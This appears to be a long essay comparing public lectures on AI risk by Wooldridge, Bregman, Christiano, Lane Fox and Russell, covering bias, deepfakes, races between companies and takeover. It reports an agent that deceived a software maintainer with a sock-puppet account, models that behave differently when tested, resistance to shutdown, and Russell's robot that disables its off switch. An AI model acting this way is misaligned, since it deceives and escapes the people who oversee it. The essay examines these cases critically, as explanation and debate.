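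He then turned to bias, which the Royal Institution calls a "very real danger". A low overall error rate can conceal it. A face-recognition system that learned mostly from one group of people might make mistakes on 1 per cent of that group and on 20 per cent of everybody else. If the favoured group supplies nine tenths of the test pictures, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent, and the developer may see nothing wrong. Testing each group separately would reveal the problem. Wooldridge told Lab News that a perfectly ethical machine free of human prejudice is only a dream.

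Vian Bakir, a professor of journalism and political communication at Bangor University, joined Wooldridge to discuss disinformation. In her written reflections on the subject, *The Truth about AI* (Emotional AI, 2023), she singles out micro-targeting, the use of personal data to send different messages to different people. It can help parties reach young adults and others who often don't vote. But when a false message reaches only the people most likely to believe it, journalists and opponents may never see it to rebut it. Bakir gives the example of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which reportedly used a Facebook tool to find people who did not support him and discourage them from voting. The targeting is evidence of an attempt to influence these voters, but it does not show how many stayed at home as a result.

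The lecture also linked algorithms to online echo chambers that encourage extreme views. The experiments on social media feeds described earlier do not support a claim that strong.

Wooldridge demonstrated deepfakes, which are false images or recordings of real people. In one common method, a network learns to reduce any face to a short description of its expression and angle. A separate network for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from the description. Feeding descriptions of one person's face into another person's network makes the second face move like the first. Wooldridge asked whether people could still trust their eyes. A video alone no longer proves that something happened, so viewers have to ask who recorded it and who vouches for it, as they already do with a written report.

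On weapons, he asked whether AI could start a war by accident and so threaten human survival. In Russell's Manchester lecture, by contrast, somebody launches the swarm on purpose. If a warning system had a one in a thousand chance each day of mistaking something harmless for an attack, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent. An officer who doubts the alarm can stop it from leading to war. But if both sides let machines respond automatically, each machine may treat the other's response as confirmation that an attack has begun.

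The lecture presented superintelligent AI as both a hope and a danger. The Royal Institution suggests that it might find radical solutions to problems such as climate change, and that people need to think carefully about what they let AI control. That is good advice, but it assumes that people will still be deciding, and the control problem concerns machines that might take that decision away from them.

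Wooldridge also asked the audience how they felt about kicking a robot dog. Such a robot stays upright because sensors measure the tilt of its body and the position of its legs, and a program calculates many times a second where to put its feet. A kick is a large error for the program to correct, but many people feel uneasy watching one. Wooldridge told BBC Science Focus that he swears at his spreadsheet most days and sees nothing wrong with swearing at ChatGPT, but that abusing a humanoid robot is different because it comes closer to abusing people. On this view, the discomfort reflects human habits and isn't evidence of what the robot feels.

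The lecture ended on whether a machine could ever be like us. Wooldridge has not ruled it out. In Big Think's *Are conscious machines possible?*, he says that the path to conscious machines is slow and complex and that human consciousness is still unexplained, but that neither makes them impossible. He was firmer about existing systems, telling Lab News that a chatbot has never experienced the world and that people who want empathy should not look to a machine.

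### How much time loss of control received

The hour-long lecture is very unlikely to have discussed loss of control at length. Bangor University's *BBC/Royal Institution Christmas Lectures 2023 on AI* times Bakir's segment at just over six minutes, from 20:17 to 26:30, or about a tenth of the programme. The lecture also covered driverless cars, bias, deepfakes, superintelligence, weapons, the robot dog and human uniqueness. As a rough estimate, equal time for all eight subjects would have given each a little over seven minutes, and loss of control was only one part of the discussion of superintelligence and weapons.

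The credits for Wooldridge's third lecture list ten contributors without giving their topics. Two of them, Russell and Elke Schwarz, work on closely related questions. Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told the Lords committee on weapons that she had worked on the ethics of new military technology for over a decade (Schwarz, *Written Evidence (AIW0009)*). By including Russell, Wooldridge gave a platform to the best-known advocate of the view he doubts, in a series that mainly explained how AI works.

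### Where Wooldridge's scepticism comes from

Wooldridge had doubts before ChatGPT was released. He began his doctorate in the late 1980s, when few people took AI seriously and progress was slow. In 2014 a large media organisation rang to ask him to discuss the risks of AI on live television. He refused, assuming it would find somebody better, but he recalls that it didn't. He waited for some organisation to offer a measured response to the growing alarm, and when none did, he began writing and speaking himself. In a chapter of his popular book *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), he attacks the singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves until they are beyond human control, and he calls it bullshit in the chapter's title. In 2023 he was specialist adviser to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models.

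Before the Christmas Lectures, Wooldridge told BBC Science Focus that he hoped to show "there's nothing to be afraid of with AI", but in the same interview he also said he wanted children to be aware of the risks. He told Lab News that he worried about people using ChatGPT to do bad things, not about ChatGPT doing them itself.

Wooldridge makes three independent claims: that language models do not reason as people do, that general-purpose AI is not near, and that extinction is not the risk to put first. A reader could accept the first claim and still expect other kinds of machine to overtake us soon. Even someone who thinks general-purpose AI is very distant could want to prepare for it first, because the work might take decades.

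### Do language models reason?

Wooldridge made his fullest recent case in February 2026, in a prize lecture called "This is not the AI we were promised". According to the abstract in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), current systems are truly remarkable but fail many basic tests of "rational intelligence". It says they contradict themselves, can't tell what is true, don't know the limits of their knowledge and are "comically suggestible". Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he contrasted pattern matching over huge amounts of data with "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem. For example, a route planner uses algorithmic intelligence when it compares all the relevant roads, whereas a language model may suggest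 a route because similar words appeared in its training text.

He added that the models have difficulty revising their beliefs coherently and have no awareness of time or the state of the world. Revising beliefs coherently means also updating other beliefs that the new information affects. For example, someone who learns that a meeting has moved from Monday to Tuesday should also plan to travel on Tuesday. A model may repeat the new date correctly and still recommend the Monday train, because nothing in its design forces one answer to agree with another.

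But people fail tests of rationality too. Psychologists have found that most people, given a description of a woman that suggests she is a feminist, rate it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. So inconsistency is better evidence that language models differ from an ideal reasoner than that they differ from people. Wooldridge's abstract compares them with the ideal reasoner, which makes his claim easier to defend but less informative about how much they differ from people.

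Training by prediction does not determine what a system can do either. A network that reliably predicts the last line of a long calculation has to carry out something like that calculation. Developers now also reward models for reaching correct answers that a computer can check, so the models learn to write out intermediate steps, try another approach and fix mistakes. They let models run ordinary programs too, which gives language models access to the algorithmic intelligence that Wooldridge says they lack.

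By late 2026 models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The claim that they only repeat patterns, without reasoning, is no longer plausible. Wooldridge accepts that they can do things most humans cannot, and his narrower point still holds. A system that proves a hard theorem can still make a mistake no competent person would make, so success at one task is a poor guide to its reliability at another, which matters when deciding whether to trust it unsupervised.

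### How near is general intelligence?

Big Think's *Michael Wooldridge* summarises one of his pieces as saying that large language models are impressive but "we are far away from achieving human-level capabilities". The Faraday lecture was also meant to show "how far we are from the dream". In *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, the interviewer Johnathan Bi (2025) attributes Wooldridge's scepticism partly to having lived through many cycles in which a breakthrough led to extravagant predictions, followed by disappointment that set the field back.

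This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including forecasts that nothing much will happen. It is weaker evidence about the technology itself. Earlier booms ended when systems proved too narrow or too expensive to be useful, and anyone predicting that this one will end the same way would need to show that current systems are about to meet a similar limit.

Russell gave a reason to expect the reverse on the World Economic Forum podcast. He argued that once a machine matches people at a task, going beyond them is not very hard, because machines have great advantages in speed, memory and bandwidth (how quickly they can take in and pass on information). Chess and Go are evidence for this. But the argument applies to each task separately, and it does not show how soon machines will match people at the remaining tasks.

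The evidence since 2023 has gone against "far away", above all the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work. Wooldridge can still fairly say that general-purpose AI has not arrived, since looking after a toddler or repairing a boiler requires a body. His emphasis on AI's lack of a body is strongest for such tasks, but weaker as a general barrier to office work, where a model can read the date, search the web and open the relevant files.

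He is more dismissive of the idea that machines would improve themselves until everything spiralled out of control, telling Bi that it is "deeply implausible". Whether he is right depends on how the gains change from one round of improvement to the next. If the first round adds 10 units of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains go 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each round instead adds a fifth more than the last, the gains go 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, growing until computing power or something else runs short. AI now writes most of the code at leading developers and does a growing part of their research, though people still direct it, so the first step towards self-improvement is hard to call implausible. Nobody yet knows which pattern later steps will follow.

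### Should extinction come first?

Wooldridge objects to the extinction debate chiefly because it distracts people from things they should be discussing. He told Bi that the subject tends to "suck all the oxygen out of the room". He thought the debate had become slightly hysterical after ChatGPT appeared and had since calmed down.

He also gave a fair account of the argument he rejects, which multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of eight million deaths, more than most dangers that governments prepare for. This method is open to objection when the probability is a guess, because anyone can make a remote possibility outweigh other concerns by imagining a large enough disaster. The objection has force if the probability really is tiny, but Russell's side thinks it is not, so the two sides disagree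 more about the probability than about the method.

Wooldridge also offered a psychological explanation for the fear. The idea of a creation turning on its maker takes hold easily because it is the plot of *Frankenstein* and a nightmare for parents. This may explain why people find the idea gripping, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true. Bi, who compared the fear to Christian predictions of the end of the world, made this point himself.

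The claim about distraction is more practical, and it is right whenever a minister or a newspaper has time for only one risk. But Wooldridge's own third lecture covered bias, disinformation and human survival in under an hour. Some of the work on these risks also overlaps, since methods for checking what a network has learned would help both a hospital looking for bias and a laboratory looking for dangerous behaviour.

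He also holds that whoever deploys an AI system is at fault if it harms someone. This is a sensible rule for assigning responsibility, but it does not keep the system under control, because the people responsible may not know what it is doing.

In late 2026, bias, fraud and disinformation were already harming people, while extinction was only a possible future harm. But the case for ignoring loss of control has become weaker, because METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to the models' limited abilities, which are growing.

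### The race between companies

Wooldridge's worries have grown since the Christmas Lectures. In March 2026 he warned on RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public radio, that intense commercial pressure could lead to a major AI disaster. By May he was telling the Guardian that a few very wealthy companies were pursuing AI while saying they feared it would go horribly wrong. Robots and Startups' *AI Expert Doesn't Worry About a Robot Takeover* quotes him explaining why they carry on: "if we back down and we don't pursue it, somebody else will". He still thought people who feared job losses or robot takeovers were worrying about the wrong things, and he was more troubled by the data, money and energy the race consumes.

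The reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, which is one of his research subjects and the topic of a popular book he published that month. Suppose two companies can each race or hold back, with these invented payoffs:

| | The other company holds back | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A company does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would have got 3 by holding back. A penalty of more than 1, imposed on every company that raced, would make holding back the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of those that raced, the penalty would have to be more than 2. This makes the problem one of enforcement. Wooldridge had already told Lab News that agreement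 would be hard because the richest companies and the most powerful countries have conflicting interests, though he cited the treaty on landmines as a sign of what might be possible.

This argument doesn't require a machine to resist its owners, so he can make it and still find a robot takeover implausible. But a company that cuts corners on today's products to stay ahead would probably do the same with more capable ones. So anyone who accepts his account of the race has a reason to take the control problem more seriously than he does.

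## Rutger Bregman's 2025 Reith Lecture and other later lectures on AI risk

Four years after Russell's series, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman returned to AI in the Reith Lectures. His 2025 series, *Moral Revolution*, was mainly about dishonest and unserious elites and the small groups of people who have reformed societies. He left AI to the last of the four lectures, "Fighting for Humanity in the Age of the Machine", which the BBC recorded at Stanford University's business school on 11 November 2025. The hosts' notice, the Corporations and Society Initiative's *2025 BBC Reith Lecture* (2025), invited the public but offered no way to watch online. BBC Radio 4's *The Reith Lectures* lists the 57-minute broadcast on 16 December. Canadian radio carried it the following month as Ideas' *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish* (2026).

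### What Bregman told Silicon Valley

Bregman started with his loss of faith. At 15 he decided that free will could not exist, and at 18 he read Darwin and soon stopped believing in God. According to the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, he found a replacement for religion in Bertrand Russell, the first Reith lecturer. Russell had campaigned against nuclear weapons and advised people to see the world as it is. Bregman thought his generation was at a similar moment, because for the first time people were building machines that might surpass human intelligence.

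Bregman organised the lecture around five questions that religions try to answer. On who we are, he said that humans succeeded through cooperation more than brainpower. On where we came from, he cited the scientist Jared Diamond, who called farming the worst mistake in human history because it brought hierarchy and oppression. He discussed AI under the third question, where we are going, as a possible new mistake on that scale.

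In *Tempering the power of the machine*, a newspaper extract from the lectures, Bregman says that AI companies are racing to create "alien minds" that nobody understands and that people may be unable to control. He does not explain why such a mind would escape control. He spends longer on what technology does to its users. He argues that the first wave of big tech captured people's attention and that the next will seek their affection, with AI companions that tell them exactly what they want to hear. He fears that people will lose control of themselves as well as of their machines.

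His evidence for the first wave includes falling literacy scores, rising teenage depression and a 70 per cent drop since 2003 in the time American teenagers spend at parties. The timing fits, since Facebook opened in 2004 and the iPhone went on sale in 2007, but comparing two dates cannot separate the effect of phones from everything else that changed in teenagers' lives over two decades. The claim about AI companions is a forecast, and the figures on parties do little to support it.

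Bregman answered the fourth question, how we should live, by pointing to the temperance movement. In the nineteenth century, sellers of alcohol faced no age limits or advertising rules, and drink consumed wages and broke up families. Women and workers organised against it and demanded higher taxes, stricter licensing or a complete ban. He expected anger at technology companies to grow in the same way, and warned Silicon Valley, "you're awakening a dragon." He mentioned polls in which people wanted more regulation by three to one.

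Finally, he said that love, friendship, knowledge, nature and attention itself are sacred. He asked listeners to consider other people's histories when judging them, to recognise their own power to act, and to try even when they can't be certain of success. Radio 4 describes the lecture as a call for privileged people in particular to take an active part in shaping the future.

### A moral appeal and an argument about objectives

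Stuart Russell had argued that a capable machine pursuing an incomplete objective would do harm no matter who built it. Making every AI executive honest and public-spirited would not solve this problem, because well-meaning engineers can leave something out of an objective as easily as greedy ones. It would largely solve the problem Bregman describes, since he blames companies that profit from human weakness.

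If someone published a safe design that cost twice as much to build, Russell would have much of what he wanted, but Bregman could explain why companies might ignore it and who might force them to use it. Russell had relied on researchers' professional pride and companies' fear of a ruinous accident. The large developers' decision not to adopt assistance games suggests that he also needed something like Bregman's account of power.

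Bregman needs something like Russell's account of machines. Temperance campaigners knew to demand taxes and licences, which reduce drinking, but campaigners who want AI kept under control still have to say what developers must do differently. In his third lecture, Bregman called for a universal basic income, fairer taxes and responsible regulation of technology. The first two would help people who lost their jobs to machines, but they would not make a machine easier to switch off.

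The comparison with alcohol has other weaknesses. Giving up drink spares a person the worst of its effects on their own body, but declining to use AI doesn't protect anyone from a machine that somebody else has lost control of. The nuclear arms race, which Bregman also mentions, is closer in this respect. Temperance is also an awkward model of success, because Americans repealed national prohibition in 1933, thirteen years after it took effect. Bregman argues that small committed groups can change history by citing groups that succeeded, such as the abolitionists and the suffragettes. Estimating how likely such a group is to succeed would require counting the failures as well.

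### The line about Donald Trump

In the first lecture, recorded in London in October 2025, Bregman called Donald Trump "the most openly corrupt president in American history". The BBC removed this sentence, the best known of the series, before broadcasting the lecture on Radio 4 on 25 November.

The BBC said it had cut one sentence from Bregman's lecture "on legal advice", according to BBC News' *Historian criticises BBC for removing Trump line from Radio 4 lecture*. The article also omits the line, on the same advice. Trump had recently threatened to sue the corporation for up to $5 billion over how the current affairs programme *Panorama* had edited one of his speeches, and the BBC's director-general had resigned over the affair.

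Bregman called the cut censorship. In a video reported by Baptist News Global, he said that the BBC had commissioned the lecture, put it through its full editorial process and recorded it in front of 500 people, and that the decision to cut the line came from the highest levels. The Independent quoted him as saying the line "wasn't a baseless accusation", and Dutch News' *Dutch writer Rutger Bregman says BBC censored lecture on Trump* (2025) reported that he considered it "defensible and plausible". He also posted a transcript with the line restored. The New Republic's *Trump Angrily Threatened to Sue BBC. Then Things Took a Darker Turn* argued that a faulty edit in *Panorama* was no reason to cut a speaker's own words from a lecture.

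The two accounts mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether the legal danger was real or the BBC was simply frightened. Outsiders cannot settle that without seeing the legal advice. The rule on due impartiality lets a Reith lecturer argue a personal view, but it did not stop the BBC from cutting the sentence. The cut also did not keep the sentence out of public view. The News Agents (2026), a British news podcast, said the lectures had never had more attention and noted with amusement that Bregman had been attacking institutions for submitting to Trump.

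The dispute was not about AI, but it affects how far the record of any Reith Lecture can be trusted. *How the BBC censored the line* (2025), from the legal blog The Empty City, noted that the line is missing from the BBC's published transcript as well as from the broadcast. The transcript therefore follows the edited programme rather than the lecture as delivered, so anyone wondering what the BBC cut from Stuart Russell's lectures could not find out from their transcripts. Legal limits of this kind also constrain some arguments more than others. A lecturer who accuses elites of wrongdoing eventually has to name some of them, and they can sue, whereas nobody can sue over the claim that a machine with a fixed objective may resist correction.

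### The 2026 Reith Lectures

The next series, *The Human Superiority Complex*, began on 24 November 2026 and is not about AI. In it, the nature writer Robert Macfarlane argues that people wrongly imagine themselves at the top of a ladder when they are part of a web of life. Each of his four lectures is about one of the elements earth, air, fire and water. In Norwich Arts Centre's *Robert Macfarlane chosen for 2026 BBC Radio 4 Reith Lectures*, he and Radio 4's controller speak only of the living world, and Ecology of the past's *BBC Reith Lecture @ IBED* (2026) describes the last lecture, recorded in Amsterdam, as a talk on how people use and manage water. In *The Clay Remembers*, the blogger Peter Pink-Howitt (2026) responded to the first lecture by pointing to a rung above us that nobody mentions. A machine more capable than people would stand on that rung, but Macfarlane's series does not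 set out to make that connection.

### Paul Christiano in Toronto

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on the evenings of 9, 10 and 11 November 2026, while Radio 4 was preparing to broadcast Macfarlane. His account of AI was far more alarming than Russell's or Bregman's. Christiano had developed training from human feedback at OpenAI, later worked on testing AI for the US government, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

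The AI Safety Foundation, a charity co-founded by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, runs the lectures with money from sponsors including the insurer Manulife. No broadcaster commissioned the speaker. According to the foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the committee that nominates speakers includes Hinton, the head of the evaluation group METR and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The speaker was therefore a specialist chosen by other specialists, whereas the BBC had chosen a historian. People bought a ticket for each night or followed online, and the foundation put all three recordings on YouTube.

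Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth as humans do today. A president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if everyone survived, he said, people would no longer govern themselves.

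If development continues as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high. Constantin (2026) reported a nearer-term figure in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If the two numbers describe the same conditions, the chance of getting through the first year is 90 per cent and the chance of getting through all three is 50 per cent, so the chance of getting through the second and third is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 per cent. That means a risk of roughly 25 per cent in each of those years. Christiano did say that much of the risk lay further out.

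These estimates are one expert's judgements, not the results of a formula. They are also hard to check, since even odds would produce an uneventful 2029 half the time. Some of Christiano's listeners remembered his claims as stronger than they were. In Wells's subtitle, a top researcher says that AI "will probably kill most of us", but Christiano gave even odds, which is less than "probably", and did not say that a takeover would kill most people. He did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That is a weaker claim, because the most likely of many causes can still be unlikely. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so at even odds of a takeover, AI would be a more likely cause of death than cancer only if a takeover killed more than about 40 per cent of people.

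His main example was a test earlier in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project. Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'* that when the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent deceived him and invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable. In 2021, Russell had no evidence this good that a machine may treat a person as an obstacle to its task. But the incident was still far from a takeover, since the agent was pursuing a narrow assignment and was caught.

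Christiano and Hinton traced such behaviour to training that rewards a high score instead of real help. They called training from human feedback, a method Christiano himself developed, a temporary band-aid. Their criticism is close to Russell's complaint about treating a reward signal as the goal itself. But Russell had regarded the momentum towards general-purpose AI as unstoppable and wanted a new design, while Christiano wanted developers to stop training bigger and smarter models for now.

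In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports why Christiano wanted to slow AI development immediately and use the time to build better brakes. AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Governments might need a year to agree on a pause and enforce it, so waiting for a clear warning could mean acting too late. Warnings may also be hard to interpret. Models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and a system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether to blame the machine, the company or the government.

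The difficulty, as Wooldridge described, is that a developer who stops may be overtaken. Christiano accepted this. In one of his worst cases, an adversary has already obtained the technology by the time the United States decides that AI is too dangerous to continue. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he proposed that laboratories halt work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. This would help against theft, but not against a rival that makes the same discoveries itself.

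### Martha Lane Fox in Cambridge

Two weeks after Christiano finished, Martha Lane Fox asked a Cambridge audience why people listen to such predictions. She co-founded the travel site lastminute.com in the early years of the web and now sits in the House of Lords. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Annual Public Policy Lecture* (2026) gives the title of her lecture as "We're all going to die! (Or are we?)". She spoke at Wolfson College on 26 November 2026. The school put a video on YouTube, and she published an edited text in her newsletter the next day.

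In *Time to write our own rules*, Lane Fox (2026) traces the idea of dangerous superintelligence from a small group of researchers to Silicon Valley boardrooms. Technology investors such as Peter Thiel began funding the research in the mid-2000s. In 2015 some of the people most worried about AI founded OpenAI, partly because they feared what would happen if somebody else developed superintelligence first. Lane Fox, who has spent years raising money, recognised that the warning was also a sales pitch, because a company that persuades investors its product can replace human intelligence can count much of the world economy as its market.

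She was right not to accuse the founders of insincerity, because a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. Her suspicion fits Bregman's lecture rather well, since he relied on technology executives for the claim that AI may be the last invention people make. It applies poorly to Christiano, who sits on the board that oversees OpenAI, because telling the company to stop training larger models is unlikely to attract investors.

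Lane Fox's stronger point is that people who are good at building a technology are not necessarily good at predicting what it will do to society. She gave herself as an example. At lastminute.com she could see how the internet would change the way people booked a weekend away, but she had no idea what it would do to politics. Her point is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of unemployment, such as the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that half of entry-level office jobs could go within five years. It is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of what the machines will be able to do, because builders know more about that.

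She was more doubtful about the people making predictions than about the danger. She said she takes seriously the possibility of systems that people cannot adequately control, and she called for independent audits and for officials who understand the technology well enough to disagree with its makers. At present, she said, when ministers ask companies about the future, they are shown the companies' products. But some of the consequences that worried her most would come from AI working extremely well in an economy unprepared for it. She thought the predictions were already affecting young people, whether or not they came true, and cited a 2026 Pew survey in which only 14 per cent of American adults under thirty expected AI to be good for society.

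Bregman had closed by urging people to recognise their agency. Lane Fox found that kind of talk infuriating when it stopped there, because a 22-year-old cannot make an employer resume hiring graduates, and telling her she has agency shifts responsibility from the powerful to her. She preferred to ask what people can influence even if they cannot control it. She pointed to a Cambridge study that divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and finds that Britain has a position in 41 of them. She noted that Japan does not own the supply chain either, but other countries need its semiconductor materials and so have to consider what it wants.

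## The two series compared with each other and with short talks

Russell and Wooldridge each had several hours of BBC time and covered many of the same subjects, but they gave different advice. This was partly because they held different beliefs and partly because they were speaking to different audiences through different media. Some of Wooldridge's opinions in the table come from interviews because he had little time for them on stage.

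| | Russell, Reith Lectures, 2021 | Wooldridge, Christmas Lectures, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | Radio 4 and World Service listeners | 11 to 17-year-olds, and anyone watching with them |
| How he explains AI | Machines that pursue objectives people give them | Networks that learn from examples and rewards |
| General-purpose AI | A long way off, but a breakthrough could come suddenly | Far off (interviews) |
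| Loss of control | The main danger, and a result of fixed objectives | A small part of the last lecture; implausible (interviews) |
| Weapons | Owners could use cheap swarms for mass killing | Machines in charge of weapons could start a war by accident |
| Consciousness | Irrelevant to the danger | Absent from current systems, possible in principle |
| Remedies | A new design for AI, a weapons treaty, redistribution | Public understanding, care over what AI controls, regulation (interviews) |

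### How far they disagree

Russell told Radio 4 listeners in 2021 that general-purpose AI was a long way off, and Wooldridge has continued to say much the same. They differed over what to do in the meantime, largely because they asked different questions. Russell asked what would happen if people built machines far more capable than themselves and kept giving them fixed objectives, while Wooldridge asked what today's machines are and what harm people might do with them. Someone could consistently accept most of both series, believing that a chatbot is a statistical tool and also that nobody should give a much more powerful machine a fixed objective.

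The two lecturers disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. In an interview published twelve days before the first Christmas Lecture was broadcast, Wooldridge said that "nobody has ever given me a plausible scenario" in which AI is an existential risk (Evans, 2023, *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*). He argued that anyone who looks at how ChatGPT works can see that it won't crawl out of the computer and take over.

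Russell would probably have agreed with Wooldridge about the ChatGPT of 2023. But in Russell's scenario, an AI system cures the acidity of the oceans and uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. That system can find new chemistry, and people have given it the means to apply that chemistry to the whole planet. Wooldridge could fairly doubt that people would grant a machine so much authority, or that they would fail to notice the falling oxygen in time. He would have to argue for those doubts separately, because looking inside a chatbot doesn't settle them.

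The two men agree that current machines have no minds but draw opposite conclusions. According to the World Socialist Movement, Russell treated machine consciousness as an "anthropocentric irrelevance" in his first lecture. A chess program wins without being aware of anything, and a machine could defeat people at more important things in the same way. Wooldridge told Evans that people wrongly imagine "a mind on the other side of the screen", when the model is only a statistical algorithm that doesn't think or consider. He finds this reassuring, but if Russell is right, the lack of a mind rules out malice without settling what a machine might do.

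Wooldridge's point would be relevant to control if a system without a mind also had no aims. A chatbot that answered a question and stopped could reasonably be described as having no aims, but that description fits less well for an agent that works on a task for hours, such as the one that deceived a software project's maintainer in the British test Christiano described.

Wooldridge probably chose his examples to suit the age of his viewers. Many teenagers already used ChatGPT and played computer games, but they had no part in negotiating arms treaties. He does not seem to have played down the danger for the children's sake, because he said the same things to Evans, whose article appeared on the website of Elsevier, a scientific publisher.

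He thought AI could do harm. He described a teenager with medical symptoms who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot and gets bad advice. Responsible companies try to block such questions, but users can get round the blocks and other companies won't bother with them. "People will die as a consequence," he told Evans. His larger fear was that language models without safeguards would spread until nobody could govern them, which the British government had called the "Wild West" scenario. This is close to Russell's fear of cheap weapons that anyone can buy, and of people who strip the safety features out of a well-designed machine. Russell's new design would not help the teenager if companies could still sell systems without it, so addressing either man's fears requires a government that can enforce rules.

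Wooldridge also mentioned a technical remedy for false statements, in which one model writes, another criticises, and they continue until they agree. This could catch careless errors, but two models trained on much the same text might agree on the same falsehood.

### Russell in seventeen minutes

Russell had made his case in a much shorter form in April 2017 at TED, an American conference that puts short talks by specialists online. *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017) lasted 17 minutes and 35 seconds, including two questions. His four Reith programmes lasted 232 minutes in total, about thirteen times as long. If he spoke for the same share of the other three programmes as he did in Manchester, he spoke for about 171 minutes across the series, compared with just under 16 at TED.

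The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because Russell published *Human Compatible* between the 2017 talk and the 2021 lectures. An argument missing from the talk may be one he had not yet worked out. The comparison also covers only what Russell said, not what audiences learned, and a viewer may well remember one good line from a short talk for longer than an hour-long lecture on the future of work.

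Russell's central argument fits into his short TED talk. He used King Midas to explain why a stated objective can differ from what people want, showed why a machine would then resist interference, and offered his three principles as the remedy. Some of what the Reith Lectures added falls outside that argument. In the TED talk, Russell did not discuss autonomous weapons, unemployment, social media or the harms AI already causes. He also did not estimate what success would be worth, saying only that there would be "no limit to what the human race can do".

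Other additions strengthen the argument. In the lectures, Russell answered the obvious objection that an engineer would be more careful than Midas, according to the BBC's online summary, *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*. Even for driving, he said, it is very hard to balance speed, safety, legality, passenger comfort and politeness to other road users. A car that gives politeness no weight will never let anyone merge, while one that gives it too much may never get out of a side road. Without this answer, a listener could think that the problem affects only foolish wishes.

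Russell also had time in the Reith Lectures to say how far off general-purpose AI might be, and to tell the story of Rutherford and Szilard as a warning against relying on such estimates. At TED he said only that machines would one day read with understanding and "very soon afterwards" would have read everything people had ever written, without indicating whether he meant in ten years or a hundred. That prediction has held up rather well, since developers later trained their models on an enormous share of the world's writing. It has held up better than his 2022 remark that language systems were "often parrot-like".

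The long version also applies the argument to corporations, which some people call profit-maximising algorithms. The World Socialist Movement reports that Russell thought it silly to blame them, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules." A company that maximises profit will neglect whatever the law fails to protect, as a machine neglects whatever its objective leaves out. Russell's remedy is to change the rules. Bregman later blamed the people who run the companies, but replacing them might not be enough, because a well-meaning chief executive under the same rules would face the same pressure to make money.

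Russell explained some things more clearly at TED, especially why a machine given an ordinary objective would resist people. He told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if it first disables its off switch. Russell then supposed that the same robot was unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to leave the switch connected. If somebody presses the switch, the robot also learns that it was doing something wrong.

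Russell told the story through the robot's thoughts, in which it asks itself how it might fail and decides to taser the other customers in Starbucks. Wooldridge dislikes this way of talking. He told Evans that describing a machine as if it wants things is convenient, but that people then read "far more into it than is actually there". Russell's argument works without the robot's thoughts, as the comparison of plans shows, but someone who had seen only the talk would have to work that out alone. Speakers with only sixteen minutes, as Russell had, usually state a result without explaining its conditions. He announced a theorem proving that people are better off with such a machine than without it, but did not mention the theorem's assumptions.

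Russell did find time to answer the objection that a machine which learns from human behaviour will learn to behave badly. He said the machine is meant to understand behaviour, not copy it. If a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the machine should infer that he cares about his children and help him send them to school. The answer is appealing, but it depends on the machine inferring the right motive, since another official might take the same bribes to pay for a boat.

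Russell also used two short comic scenes at TED to show how hard it is to serve many people at once. In the first, a man has forgotten his twentieth wedding anniversary and has a meeting with the secretary-general that evening. His digital assistant delays the secretary-general's plane, which helps one household at the expense of everyone else on board. In the second, a tired and hungry man asks his robot for dinner, and it leaves for South Sudan because people there need it more. The robot gives everyone's needs equal weight, and since someone is always in greater need than its owner, it will never cook his dinner and nobody will buy one. A useful machine would need to favour its owner without ignoring strangers. Russell didn't say how much it should favour its owner, and told the audience that he was looking for economists, sociologists and moral philosophers to work with.

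### Questions from the audience

TED's head, Chris Anderson, asked Russell two hard questions in the last two minutes. He first asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading literature, discovering that people value knowledge above ignorance, and rewriting its own program to remove the uncertainty. Russell answered that the robot is supposed to learn more, and that it will become "more certain as it becomes more correct". He added that it would have to allow for bias in what it reads, because books are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men.

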